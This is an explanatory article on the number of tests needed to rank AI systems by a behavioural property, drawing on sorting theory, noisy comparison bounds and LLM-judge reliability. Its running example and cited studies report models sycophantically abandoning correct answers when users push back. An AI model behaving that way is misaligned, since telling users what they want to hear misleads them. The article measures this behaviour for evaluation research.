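# How many behavioural tests it takes to rank AI systems by a property

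## What is ranked, what a test returns and what counts as a query

To rank AI systems by a property such as honesty, skill or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an evaluator can test their behaviour and order them by the results. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that rankings influence which models organisations deploy, where developers invest and how policymakers respond. Tests cost money and any single test can give the wrong answer, so the evaluator has to decide how many to run. For eight systems, the number ranges from fewer than twenty, if every test gives the right answer, to many thousands, if the systems are nearly equal.

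The evaluator here has black-box access, which means sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs without seeing its weights or internal computations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, and white-box access provides full activations. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) concentrates on black-box methods partly because the internals of large neural networks are hard to use even when the weights are open.

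### The property and the running example

An evaluator who sees only outputs can rank systems only by properties that show in behaviour, meaning how often or how strongly a system does a certain thing over a stated set of situations. Suppose the evaluator wants to rank eight systems, A to H, by how rarely they abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Each test starts with a question whose answer the evaluator knows. The system answers correctly, the user objects without offering any evidence, and the system answers again. A system's abandonment rate is the share of its correct first answers that it then gives up.

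The word "correct" matters in that definition because a plain count of changed answers would lump together dropping a wrong answer and dropping a right one. *SPINE* (2026), a test of sycophancy over long conversations, treats a collapse as sycophancy only if the model first stated the right position. On arithmetic problems in Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the calculation under pressure and dropped wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Haiku 4.5, from the same company, dropped right answers more readily than wrong ones when the user asserted the opposite.

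The wording of the objection matters just as much. Huang and Zhang also gave models a set of moral questions, which have no answer key, and compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who merely disputed the answer. The rankings of ten models under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. Compared with a control without pressure, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated an opinion and under 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that models followed the user 14 to 50 points more often when the objection named a specific answer. In the running example, the user therefore always asserts a particular wrong answer, using the same sentence for every system. A bare "are you sure?" might well rank the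 same eight systems differently.

If each system faces objections only on the questions it got right, a weak system faces them only on easy questions. In one comparison, Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only the 36 questions that both models answered correctly unaided. The running example likewise uses only questions that all eight systems get right, which means it measures the property on fairly easy material.

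### Winners, graded differences and separate scores

A judge, which may be a person or a language model, reads the conversations and gives one of three kinds of verdict. In a binary comparison, the judge reads A's and B's conversations and names the system that held its answer better. In a graded comparison, the judge also says how much better. For a separate score, the judge reads one conversation and grades it without reference to any other system.

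Papers grade preferences on different scales. *CARE* (2026) uses a prompt with six levels, from A "far superior" to B "far superior", converts them to a scale from −3 to 3 and forbids ties. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), human annotators choose among three strengths of preference and lean towards the shorter response when they see no difference. For *Command A* (2025), the technical report on its model, the company Cohere had annotators score each response from 1 to 5 and then compare the two on a five-level scale. Cohere merged strong and weak preferences into plain wins when it computed win rates, and found that using the finer scale did not change the order of the models.

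A comparison that returns only a winner doesn't show how large the difference is, and a judge required to choose will name a winner even when the difference is small. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two small OpenAI models as judges on 29 tasks. Their average scores for the competing responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet the same judges still named winners in direct comparisons. This may be a reason to prefer scores, though the evidence on which method is more reliable is mixed. *SCAN* (2025) cites earlier studies in which comparisons were more reliable than separate scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found scores more reliable when responses were manipulated to include distracting features that the judge favoured. About 35% of comparisons flipped, against 9% of scores.

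### What one query costs

A query is one test whose result the evaluator sees. Counts of queries are only comparable when their unit is the same, because a comparison uses two model runs and one judgement, while a separate score uses one run and one judgement. In the running example a run is the whole conversation, with both of the system's answers. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so the possible purchases look like this:

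| Purchase | Model runs | Judgements | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 comparisons, binary or graded | 2,800 | 1,400 | 50 per pair |
| 2,800 separate scores | 2,800 | 2,800 | 350 per system |
| 1,400 separate scores | 1,400 | 1,400 | 175 per system |
| 9,800 comparisons of stored runs | 2,800 | 9,800 | 350 per pair |

Which row is cheapest depends on whether runs or judgements cost more. If a script can check the final answer against a key, as Gupta and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions, judgements cost almost nothing and runs account for nearly all the cost. If human experts read every conversation, most of the cost is in the judgements. In the last row, the evaluator runs all eight systems on the same 350 questions, keeps the conversations and has a judge compare every pair on every question. This gives seven times as many comparisons as the first row from the same number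 of runs. The comparisons are not independent, though, because one unlucky run by A counts against it in seven of them.

Scoring each system separately scales better than comparing every pair. Going from eight systems to twenty requires 2.5 times as many scores, if the number per system stays the same, but increases the number of pairs from 28 to 190. *SCAN* avoids pairwise comparison for this reason. However, a sorting method can skip most of the pairs and infer their results.

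### Full orders, top places and tiers

The number of tests needed also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Eight systems can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but there are only 56 possible top threes and eight possible choices for the best system. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) treats all of these goals as one problem, in which the systems are divided by rank into groups whose sizes the evaluator fixes in advance. Groups of one and seven identify the best system, groups of three and five identify the top three, and eight groups of one give the full order.

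Real systems often do not separate into a clear order. An evaluator can then report tiers, which are groups of systems that the data do not distinguish, and let the data determine their sizes. An evaluator can also report a rank set for each system, which is the range of ranks that the data leave open at a stated confidence. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) allows a top-k set, such as a top-three list, to contain more than k models when some of them tie.

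These sets can be very wide. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds 13 models in the leading tier of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, if each model's interval covers 80% of the probability over its possible ranks, and 29 if it covers 99%. Sargent and colleagues found that the first-place model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, had a rank set running from 1 to 29 in October 2026.

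Whatever the goal, the evaluator has to accept some chance that the final ranking contains a mistake. This chance is called the failure probability, written δ. Heckel and colleagues call a method δ-accurate if it gets every group right with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, no more than one in twenty repetitions of the whole study may end with a wrong result. This is stricter than 95% confidence in each pair. A full order of eight systems contains seven neighbouring pairs, and if the evaluator gets each pair right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of getting all seven right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

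The evaluator can decide in advance which systems to compare on which questions, or can test adaptively, using earlier results to choose the next test. Once A has beaten H in nearly every comparison, comparing them again adds little, and testing D against E is a better use of money. In the procedure of Heckel and colleagues, each unsettled system is compared with randomly chosen opponents until its share of wins places it clearly in one group, after which it is no longer tested. Adaptive designs save tests, but they compare some pairs far more often than others, and the analysis has to correct for that.

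### The Bradley–Terry model

To say how often the better system wins, most of the literature uses the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a single number, its strength, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_A − w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the strengths. If A is stronger by 0.405, then e^−0.405 is about 0.667, and A wins with probability 1 / 1.667, or 60%. The gap Δ, the better system's chance of winning minus one half, is 0.1, and the error rate p, the chance that one comparison names the wrong system, is 0.4. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves the win probabilities unchanged, so analysts have to choose a zero point. Sargent and colleagues make the strengths sum to zero, and the table below sets H to zero.

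In the running example, each system is 0.405 stronger than the next. The abandonment rates are invented, but the middle ones are realistic. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models reversed between 13% and 27.5% of their correct judgements when users made false counter-claims.

| System | Abandonment rate | Strength | A's chance of beating it |
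|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3% | 2.84 | – |
| B | 6.3% | 2.43 | 60% |
| C | 9.1% | 2.03 | 69% |
| D | 13.0% | 1.62 | 77% |
| E | 18.4% | 1.22 | 84% |
| F | 25.2% | 0.81 | 88% |
| G | 33.6% | 0.41 | 92% |
| H | 43.2% | 0 | 94% |

To relate the rates to the strengths, suppose A and B lapse independently, each at a constant rate across questions. A holds its answer while B gives way on about 6% of questions, and the reverse happens on about 4%, so A wins 60% of the questions that separate them. On the other 90% both do the same thing, nearly always holding firm, and a judge who must name a winner has to rely on finer signs such as hedging or a half-apology. The running example assumes that these signs also favour A 60% of the time, which makes A's overall chance of beating B 60%. This assumption is generous. If the judge chose at random on those questions instead, A's overall chance would fall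 to 51%.

An evaluator can also rank systems without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Heckel and colleagues rank them by their chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. This gives the same order as the Bradley–Terry strengths when the model holds, and still makes sense when it doesn't. They proved that, as long as no system is almost certain to beat another, assuming the model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor. The running example still uses the model because it predicts the result for every pair from one number per system.

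### Chance, prompts and the judge

A loses to B for several reasons, and repeating the test helps with some more than others. One is that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can end with the model keeping its answer or abandoning it. Running the conversation many times and averaging the results removes this variation. Gupta and colleagues took 20 replies per question for that reason. If a model gives way in a fifth of its replies, an evaluator who reads only the most likely reply to each question will see it keep its answer every time.

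Results also depend on which questions the evaluator happened to draw, and repeating the same questions does not reduce that source of variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The lead would be the same on every rerun, but a fresh draw of 100 questions would typically shift a model's score by about five. The differences between questions can be large. Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion raised Sonnet 5's rate of changed verdicts by 92 points on the ten moral questions where the model was least settled, against 25.5 points over the whole set. To account for such differences, Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, treat the number of contexts (combinations of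 user and task) and the number of repeated comparisons within each context as separate budgets.

The judge contributes both random and systematic error. Yagubyan's judges departed from their own majority verdict in an average of 13.6% of repeated comparisons, and taking a majority vote over repeated judgements reduces this random error. Repeating judgements or adding questions does not remove a judge's consistent biases, such as favouring whichever response comes first. That bias amounted to 8.6 percentage points in Anand (2026), *Ask Which, Not How Good*. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between judges as between reruns of one judge.

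## The minimum number of comparisons when every answer is correct

Suppose for now that none of these errors occur, so every comparison correctly shows which system has more of the property. The evaluator then never needs to repeat a comparison and only has to choose which pairs to compare. Computer scientists call this the sorting problem, and their results give the smallest number of comparisons needed to rank a set of systems. The counts below are of binary comparisons, except where a judge ranks several systems at once.

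### Counting the possible orders

Any of the eight systems can come first, any of the other seven second, and so on, which gives 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 8! = 40,320 possible orders. If the evaluator compares D with G and D wins, that rules out every order with G above D and leaves 20,160. Comparing A with F next would halve that number again, whichever wins. Comparing G with H would be a worse choice. It would leave 6,720 orders if G won but 13,440 if H won, and H is more likely to win because G has already lost once.

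In the worst case, no comparison rules out more than half of the remaining orders. Each comparison splits them into two groups, one for each possible answer, and the larger group contains at least half of them. If the true order is always in the larger group, at least n!/2^q of the n! possible orders remain after q comparisons. The evaluator can stop only when a single order remains, so 2^q must be at least n!, which means q must be at least log₂(n!). For eight systems, log₂(40,320) is about 15.3, and since q must be a whole number, the minimum is at least 16.

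Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, describe a sorting method as a binary decision tree. Each fork is a comparison, each end point is a complete order, and the length of the longest path from top to bottom is the number of comparisons in the worst case. A tree with 15 levels of forks has at most 32,768 end points, too few for the 40,320 possible orders of eight systems, so ranking them takes at least 16 comparisons in the worst case. The bound also applies to adaptive testing, because the tree can contain a different next comparison for every history of answers.

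### Merge insertion on the eight systems

Sixteen comparisons are also enough to rank eight systems, using a method that L. R. Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959, now known as merge insertion. It compares the systems in pairs, sorts the winners, then inserts the losers into the order one at a time. The table applies it to the running example. The initial pairing is arbitrary because the evaluator does not yet know that the letters are in order.

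| Stage | Comparisons | Count | Order established so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair off | D–G, A–F, B–C, E–H | 4 | Four separate pairs |
| Sort the winners | A–D, B–E, A–B, B–D, D–E | 5 | A, B, D, E, H |
| Insert C | C–E, C–D | 2 | A, B, C, D, E, H |
| Insert G | G–E, G–H | 2 | A, B, C, D, E, G, H |
| Insert F | F–D, F–G, F–E | 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |

The winners of the four pairs are D, A, B and E. The evaluator sorts them the same way, by pairing them off, comparing the two winners and then inserting D below A. H goes to the bottom without a further test because it has already lost to E, the weakest of the four. C, G and F still have to be placed, each somewhere below the system that beat it.

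The order of these insertions affects how many comparisons are needed. C lost to B, so it has to go somewhere among D, E and H. That gives four possible places, and two comparisons are exactly enough to choose among them. G then has at most four possible places too, wherever C went. If the evaluator inserted G first, C would have five possible places among four systems, which can take three comparisons, and the total would rise to 17. Merge insertion avoids the extra comparison by ordering the insertions so that, where possible, the number of places is a power of two.

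The evaluator has now compared 16 of the 28 pairs and inferred the other 12. For example, A ranks above H because A beat B, B beat E and E beat H. Neighbours in the order cannot be inferred this way. Hu, van Melkebeek and Morgan (2024), in *Lower Bound Techniques in the Comparison-Query Model and Inversion Minimization on Trees*, point out that if two orders differ only by a swap of neighbours, only a comparison between those neighbours can distinguish them. Every method therefore has to compare A with B, B with C and so on through G with H, and all seven of these pairs appear in the table. An evaluator who already has a correct guess at the order, perhaps from an older ranking, can confirm it with only these seven comparisons.

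Without such a guess, a lucky order saves very few comparisons. If all orders are equally likely, no method can average fewer than log₂(n!) comparisons, which is roughly n log₂ n − 1.443n for large n. In *On the Average Case of MergeInsertion* (2019), Stober and Weiß proved that merge insertion averages at most about n log₂ n − 1.4005n comparisons, ignoring terms that grow more slowly than n.

### When the bound is out of reach

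Merge insertion attains the counting bound for up to eleven systems. It also does so for 20 and 21, as Audet (2025) notes in *Optimal sorting with comparisons involving three elements*. For twelve systems the bound is 29 comparisons, but the minimum is 30. Twelve systems have about 479 million possible orders and 29 binary answers can distinguish about 537 million, so a method that used only 29 comparisons would have to split the remaining orders nearly in half almost every time. Mark Wells showed by computer search in the 1960s that no method can do this.

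A larger margin doesn't guarantee that the comparisons will be enough either. The number of possible orders of sixteen systems is only 59% of the number of outcomes that 45 binary answers can distinguish, close to the 62% for eight systems and 16 answers. Donald Knuth, who wrote the standard reference work on sorting, conjectured that 45 comparisons would be enough, but an exhaustive search by Stober and Weiß showed that sixteen systems need 46. One extra comparison would make little practical difference to an evaluator.

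### Cheaper goals

Finding only the best of n systems takes n − 1 comparisons, or seven for eight systems. Each comparison produces one loser, and seven systems must each lose at least once before the eighth is certain to be the best. Counting outcomes gives a much weaker lower bound of three comparisons, because three comparisons have 2³ = 8 possible outcomes, enough to distinguish eight possible winners. Cremer (2026) makes the same point in *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* with the example of finding the smallest of four elements, which has four possible answers but takes three comparisons.

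Finding the best two of n systems takes n − 2 + ⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons, where the brackets mean rounding up, so eight systems need nine. The evaluator can run a knockout tournament. The first seven comparisons in the table above form one, with A–D and B–E as the semi-finals and A–B as the final. A wins after beating F, D and B. The second-best system can have lost only to A, so it must be one of those three, and two more comparisons find it. The losing finalist is not necessarily second-best, because a stronger system may have met A in an earlier round.

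For lower ranks, Cremer cites Hadian and Sobel's general upper bound of n − i + (i − 1)⌈log₂(n + 2 − i)⌉ comparisons to find the system at rank i among n. For the third-best of eight, the bound is 11. Finding that system also reveals which two are above it, so the same 11 comparisons are enough for a top-three list, though possibly not for the order of the first two. Systems nearer the middle take more comparisons to find. Among sixteen, the best takes 15 and the seventh takes 28, which Cremer showed by constructing a method that matches a known lower bound. Ranking all sixteen takes 46.

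Adding a system to a finished ranking takes few comparisons. The evaluator compares the new system with one near the middle, discards the half of the ranking where it cannot belong, and repeats. A ninth system could go in any of nine places, and since log₂ 9 is about 3.2, placing it takes up to four comparisons. If the other eight were still unsorted, finding its rank would take eight comparisons, because according to Hu and colleagues it would have to be compared with each of them. Sorting eight systems and then inserting the ninth takes 20 comparisons in the worst case, one more than sorting all nine from scratch.

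| Systems | Every pair | Counting bound | Full order | Best | Best two | Adding one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 12 | 66 | 29 | 30 | 11 | 14 | 4 |
| 16 | 120 | 45 | 46 | 15 | 18 | 5 |
| 20 | 190 | 62 | 62 | 19 | 23 | 5 |

The advantage of sorting over testing every pair grows with the number of systems. Testing every pair takes less than twice as many comparisons as sorting for eight systems, but about three times as many for 20.

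### Tests that rank several systems at once

A judge can also read conversations from k systems and rank the systems. One such query settles k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or ten pairs for five systems. *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) introduces the idea with a well-known puzzle about finding the three fastest of 25 horses when only five can race at a time. Five heats rank the horses within each group of five, and a sixth race between the heat winners finds the fastest horse. Only five others can still be second or third overall: the second and third horses from the champion's heat, the runner-up in the sixth race, the horse that finished second to that runner-up in its heat, and the third-placed horse in the sixth race. A seventh race between these five determines second and third place.

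The BlitzRank algorithm solves the puzzle in seven races without any instructions specific to it. It stores every result in a graph and adds whatever those results imply. It then queries candidates near the top whose positions are still undetermined. It stops once the graph shows how each of the top m items compares with every other item.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that ⌈(n − 1)/(k − 1)⌉ queries are enough to find the best of n items when the judge ranks k items per query. Each query rules out the k − 1 items that don't come first, and n − 1 items must be ruled out in total. With eight systems, the evaluator needs four queries if the judge ranks three at a time and three if the judge ranks four. Setting k to 2 gives the seven binary comparisons from before.

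The corresponding result for the top m is a conjecture. Agrawal and colleagues expect the number of queries to grow no faster than

(n − 1)/(k − 1) + ((m − 1)/(k − 1)) · log_k m

up to a constant factor. The first term is the cost of finding the winner and the second is the cost of filling the remaining places. For m above 1, they have proved only that the algorithm finishes within n(n − 1)/2 queries, which is no better than comparing every pair. Their simulations look much more favourable. With 100 to 800 items and groups of 2 to 50, the algorithm never used more than 1.25 times the number from a concrete version of the formula. Sorting 100 items completely in groups of ten took between 35 and 39 queries over 20 random starting orders. But the simulations covered only random, sorted and reversed starting orders, and the paper acknowledges that an order designed to defeat the algorithm could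 take longer.

The counting argument also applies to ranking all n systems. There are n! possible orders, and a query that ranks k systems has k! possible answers, so a full ranking takes at least log(n!)/log(k!) queries. For eight systems ranked three at a time, this gives a lower bound of six, but the best method Audet found takes eight. It uses two queries to rank two groups of three, then six more to merge those groups with the two remaining systems. According to Audet, simple enumeration can check such results for up to eight systems but is impractical for nine, and groups larger than three remain an open problem.

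Eight queries that each compare three systems require the judge to read 24 conversations, while sixteen binary comparisons require 32, so halving the number of queries cuts the reading by only a quarter.

### What the numbers assume

All these methods except BlitzRank assume that the systems have one true order with no ties. Inferring the result of one comparison from others fails if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. BlitzRank reports these three as tied. If D and E tied, merge insertion would still rank one above the other, and the result would not show that the choice was arbitrary. All the methods, including BlitzRank, assume that every answer is correct.

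Ranking eight systems takes at least sixteen comparisons even when answers can be wrong, because the counting argument does not depend on the answers being correct. Fifteen binary answers can form only 32,768 different sequences, and each sequence leads to one final ranking. If all 40,320 orders are equally likely at the start, fifteen comparisons produce the right one at most 81% of the time, however good the judge is. An evaluator who accepts a failure probability of 0.05 therefore still needs at least sixteen. Fewer can suffice only if the evaluator already knows something about the order or the answers have more than two levels.

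The methods are far less robust than the bound. Merge insertion compares each pair at most once, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. In the running example, where the higher-ranked of two neighbours wins only 60% of the time, it returns the true order only if all sixteen answers in the table are right. Multiplying their probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model gives a chance of about 0.2%, or one in 500.

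## Comparisons that are wrong at a fixed rate

An evaluator with an unreliable judge can compare the same pair more than once. The simplest model of wrong answers can be used to estimate how many extra comparisons this takes. It assumes that the judge picks the wrong system with the same probability p, below one half, in every comparison, and that errors are independent, even between repeated comparisons of the same pair. The counts below are again of binary comparisons, except under the last heading.

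Real error rates differ between pairs, because a judge confuses A with B more easily than A with H. The repetition and search methods below still work if p is only an upper limit on the error rate. In the running example that limit is 0.4, the error rate for systems next to each other in the ranking.

### Repeating every comparison

The obvious remedy is to repeat each comparison and take the majority answer. Merge insertion needs up to 16 correct results to rank eight systems, so to keep the failure probability δ at 0.05, the evaluator can allow each majority an error probability of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. If each answer is wrong with probability p = 0.1, seven answers per pair are enough, for a total of up to 112. At p = 0.4, each pair needs 183 answers, for a total of up to 2,928.

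The number of tests per system also rises as the list gets longer. Sorting n systems takes about n log n comparisons if none are wrong. When comparisons can be wrong, each one is another chance to fail, so a longer list needs more reliable majorities. A majority's error probability falls exponentially with the number of answers, so the number of repetitions per comparison only has to grow in proportion to log n. The total is therefore n(log n)² tests up to a constant factor, which computer scientists call "order n(log n)²".

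Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) state in *Computing with Noisy Information* that majority voting turns any method that takes d comparisons without errors into one that takes order d log(d/δ) comparisons with them. The number of repetitions of each comparison also depends on how close p is to one half. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026), which uses the same argument for a different problem, gives this number as order log(N/δ)/(½ − p)² for a method that makes at most N comparisons. Going from p = 0.4 to p = 0.45 therefore roughly quadruples the repetitions needed.

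Repeating every comparison a fixed number of times is wasteful, because many pairs look settled long before the last repetition. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a better rule, in which the evaluator starts from even odds on which system is better, updates the odds after every answer and stops once they are extreme enough. Every win changes the odds by the same factor, (1 − p)/p, so the evaluator stops when one system leads by a certain number of wins.

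At p = 0.4, each win multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a lead of 15 wins gives odds of about 438 to 1. The better system's lead grows by 0.2 per comparison on average, so reaching 15 takes about 75 comparisons. Sixteen pairs then take about 1,200 comparisons on average, instead of 2,928. Under the same rule in the running example, where distant pairs produce fewer errors, the pairs in the merge insertion table together take about 810 on average.

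### A search that can go back

Stopping early reduces the number of comparisons but doesn't remove the extra factor of log n. Feige and colleagues removed it by using a search that can correct its earlier mistakes. Their method builds the ranking one system at a time, searching the existing order for each new system's place.

Suppose the evaluator has ranked every system except D, in the order A, B, C, E, F, G, H. The search compares D with E, the system in the middle. If the result wrongly favours E, the search moves to the lower half. Before going further, it compares D with E again to check that D belongs there. D will probably win this time. Any such contradiction suggests an earlier mistake, so the search goes back a step. The second result might be the wrong one, but then the search will probably return to the lower half.

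Once the search has narrowed the range to a single place, it keeps comparing D with the systems on either side. Each confirmation moves the search one step forward along a chain of further checks, and each contradiction moves it one step back. Repeating the comparisons a fixed number of times can ensure that every step goes in the right direction with probability at least 2/3, so correct steps soon outnumber wrong ones. Feige and colleagues prove that order log(n/δ) steps are enough to end at the right place with probability 1 − δ.

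Majority voting makes every step of the search nearly certain, including early steps whose errors would have shown up in later answers, whereas the backtracking search has to make only the final place nearly certain. Inserting all n systems by backtracking search, with a failure probability of δ/n for each, takes order n log(n/δ) comparisons. Feige and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

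Errors increase the number of comparisons by different amounts for other goals. Finding the best of n systems takes order n log(1/δ) comparisons, so the number per system does not grow with n. One method is a knockout tournament with longer matches in later rounds, which Feige and colleagues compare to the NBA championship. Each pair plays one game in the first round, three in the second and five in the third. The number of pairs halves each round, so the total number of games stays proportional to n. Eight systems play 4 + 6 + 5 = 15 games. If every game has error rate p, the best system wins this tournament 87% of the time at p = 0.1 but only 27% of the time at p = 0.4. Multiplying the games in every round by a factor of order log(1/δ) raises those chances.

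Finding the top K systems takes order n log(m/δ) comparisons, where m is the smaller of K and n − K. Merging two finished rankings takes order n log(n/δ), the same as sorting from scratch. If comparisons were never wrong, merging would take only order n. An evaluator who combines two old leaderboards still has to find which systems are neighbours in the combined list and be sure of the order of each neighbouring pair.

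### The exact constant and channel capacity

"Order n log n" leaves out the constant, which matters a great deal to someone paying for comparisons. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, narrowed it down without settling it. At p = 0.1, according to Gu and Xu, their results placed it between about 1.88 and 6.21. Gu and Xu then found its exact value. For large n, the number of comparisons that is both necessary and sufficient is

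(1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))) · n log₂ n

where

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

I(p) is a channel capacity, a concept from communication theory. If a line transmits zeros and ones but flips each with probability p, its capacity is the most information, in bits per symbol, that a sender can reliably transmit. A judge who errs at rate p can be modelled the same way. A comparison that is always right carries one bit, and one that is right half the time carries none. The capacity is 0.53 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.029 bits at p = 0.4. At the higher error rate, the evaluator needs about 34 answers to learn as much as one answer that is always correct could convey.

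The term 1/I(p) accounts for the comparisons needed to identify the true order. Singling out one of n! orders takes log₂(n!) bits, which is close to n log₂ n for large n, and each comparison supplies at most I(p) bits.

The other term counts the comparisons needed to be sure of the order of neighbours in the ranking, which the evaluator has to compare directly, just as in sorting without errors. There are about n pairs of neighbours, so each check may fail with a probability of only about 1/n. Under the stopping rule described earlier, each pair then takes about log₂ n/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)) comparisons. In the previous section, seven comparisons were enough to confirm a correct order of eight systems. At p = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, confirming it by comparing each pair until one system leads by 13 wins takes about 455 comparisons.

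Gu and Xu show that the same comparisons cannot serve both purposes, so the evaluator needs both sets in full. They consider an easier version of the problem, dividing the true order into blocks of about log n consecutive systems and not requiring the evaluator to sort within a block. Finding the order of the blocks still takes nearly all the information, which has to come from comparisons between different blocks. Most neighbours share a block, so the comparisons that settle their order are additional.

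Their optimal method follows the same division. It sorts a small random sample of the systems, uses the sample to divide the rest into short lists, and only then makes the comparisons needed for near-certainty within each list. Methods that insert one system at a time cannot match it because they need near-certainty about the neighbours on both sides of every insertion. This doubles the second term and raises the constant at p = 0.4 from 43 to about 51.5.

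The table applies these results to eight systems. The last three rows are for δ = 0.05.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Information per comparison, in bits | 0.53 | 0.029 |
| Constant in front of n log₂ n | 2.28 | 43 |
| Gu and Xu's formula with n = 8 | 55 | 1,031 |
| Lower bound on the average, from capacity alone | 27 | 490 |
| Merge insertion, stopping each pair at a fixed lead (average) | 60 | 1,200 |
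| Merge insertion with majority votes | 112 | 2,928 |

Gu and Xu's asymptotic formula becomes accurate only as n grows, so for eight systems it gives at most the order of magnitude. It assumes that a ranking takes n log₂ n = 24 bits, although identifying one of 40,320 orders takes only 15.3. At p = 0 it would give 24 comparisons, though 16 are enough. On the other hand, it has no term for δ, and an error of 1/n per neighbouring pair is far too lenient when n is 8 and the evaluator wants to be right 95% of the time.

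The lower bound in the table does hold for eight systems. An evaluator who accepts a 5% failure probability needs about 14.2 bits of information, and dividing that by the capacity gives a lower bound on the average number of comparisons for any method. If every pair had an error rate of 0.4, the best method for eight systems would take between 490 and 1,200 comparisons on average. That is at least thirty times as many as it would take if every answer were correct.

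### Placing a new system in a finished ranking

Leaderboards rarely start from nothing. More often a developer releases one new system and the evaluator wants to know where it belongs among those already ranked. For this task, Gu and Xu show that the average number of comparisons is, again for large n,

(1 − δ) · log₂ n / I(p) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))

With n = 8, p = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the first part comes to 98 and the second to 74, or about 170 comparisons. Without errors, at most four were needed. The factor of 2 is there because a new system usually has two neighbours, one above and one below, and the evaluator has to be sure about both.

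This figure is also approximate, but a simple method comes reasonably close to it. An ordinary search through the ranking takes at most four steps, and if the evaluator repeats the comparison at each step until one system leads by 11 wins, the average is at most 220 comparisons. According to the formula, reducing the failure probability from 5% to 1% raises the number of comparisons only from about 172 to 216.

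Both calculations assume that the existing ranking is correct. If the evaluator has ranked D and E in the wrong order, the search may produce comparison results that don't fit any position in the ranking.

### Adaptive and fixed designs

All the methods so far choose each comparison in the light of earlier answers. An evaluator may prefer to fix the whole plan in advance, for example to run everything in one batch or to publish the protocol before testing. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, worked out what that costs. With p and δ held constant, the number of comparisons grows as follows:

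| Goal | Adaptive | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Full order | n log n | n² log n |
| Best system | n | between n² and n² log n |
| Place of one new system | log n | n |

A fixed plan needs more tests because the evaluator doesn't yet know which systems are neighbours in the ranking and so need direct comparison. The plan must include enough tests to settle every pair, although only seven of the 28 pairs among eight systems are neighbours. Finding the best system has the same difficulty, because any pair could be the top two.

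At p = 0.4, comparing each of the 28 pairs about 207 times is enough to make all the majorities right with probability 0.95. That is roughly 5,800 comparisons, almost five times as many as merge insertion with early stopping needs. A more careful analysis of the data would need somewhat fewer. The disadvantage of comparing every pair grows with the number of systems, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neighbours.

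Zhu and colleagues separate this choice from whether the total number of comparisons is fixed or may depend on the answers. Their upper and lower bounds match up to constant factors for adaptive methods with a variable total. For a fixed total, a gap remains between them when both p and δ are very small.

### Errors that stay the same when repeated

Repeating a comparison helps only if the result can change. When errors are persistent, the comparison of D with E is wrong with probability p, and repeating it always gives the same result. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*, give the example of a study with only enough money for one expert opinion on each pair.

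Under this model, no method can guarantee the exact order, even if it compares all 28 pairs. If all orders are equally likely beforehand, the evaluator's best guess is the order that makes the observed answers most likely. That order always agrees with the answer for each pair of systems it ranks next to each other, because otherwise swapping the pair would fit the data better. The guess can therefore be right only if all seven comparisons between true neighbours are right, which happens 48% of the time at p = 0.1 and less than 3% of the time at p = 0.4.

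The realistic aim is an order that is nearly right. Researchers measure this by how many positions each system is from its true rank. In *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2017) proved that no method for ranking n systems can reliably keep the worst misplacement below order log n positions, and that none can keep the expected sum of all misplacements below order n. The logarithm arises because, in a long list, some system will lose by chance to a whole run of slightly weaker ones, and the longest such run grows with log n. The limit on the sum is more encouraging, because it allows the average misplacement to stay constant as the list grows.

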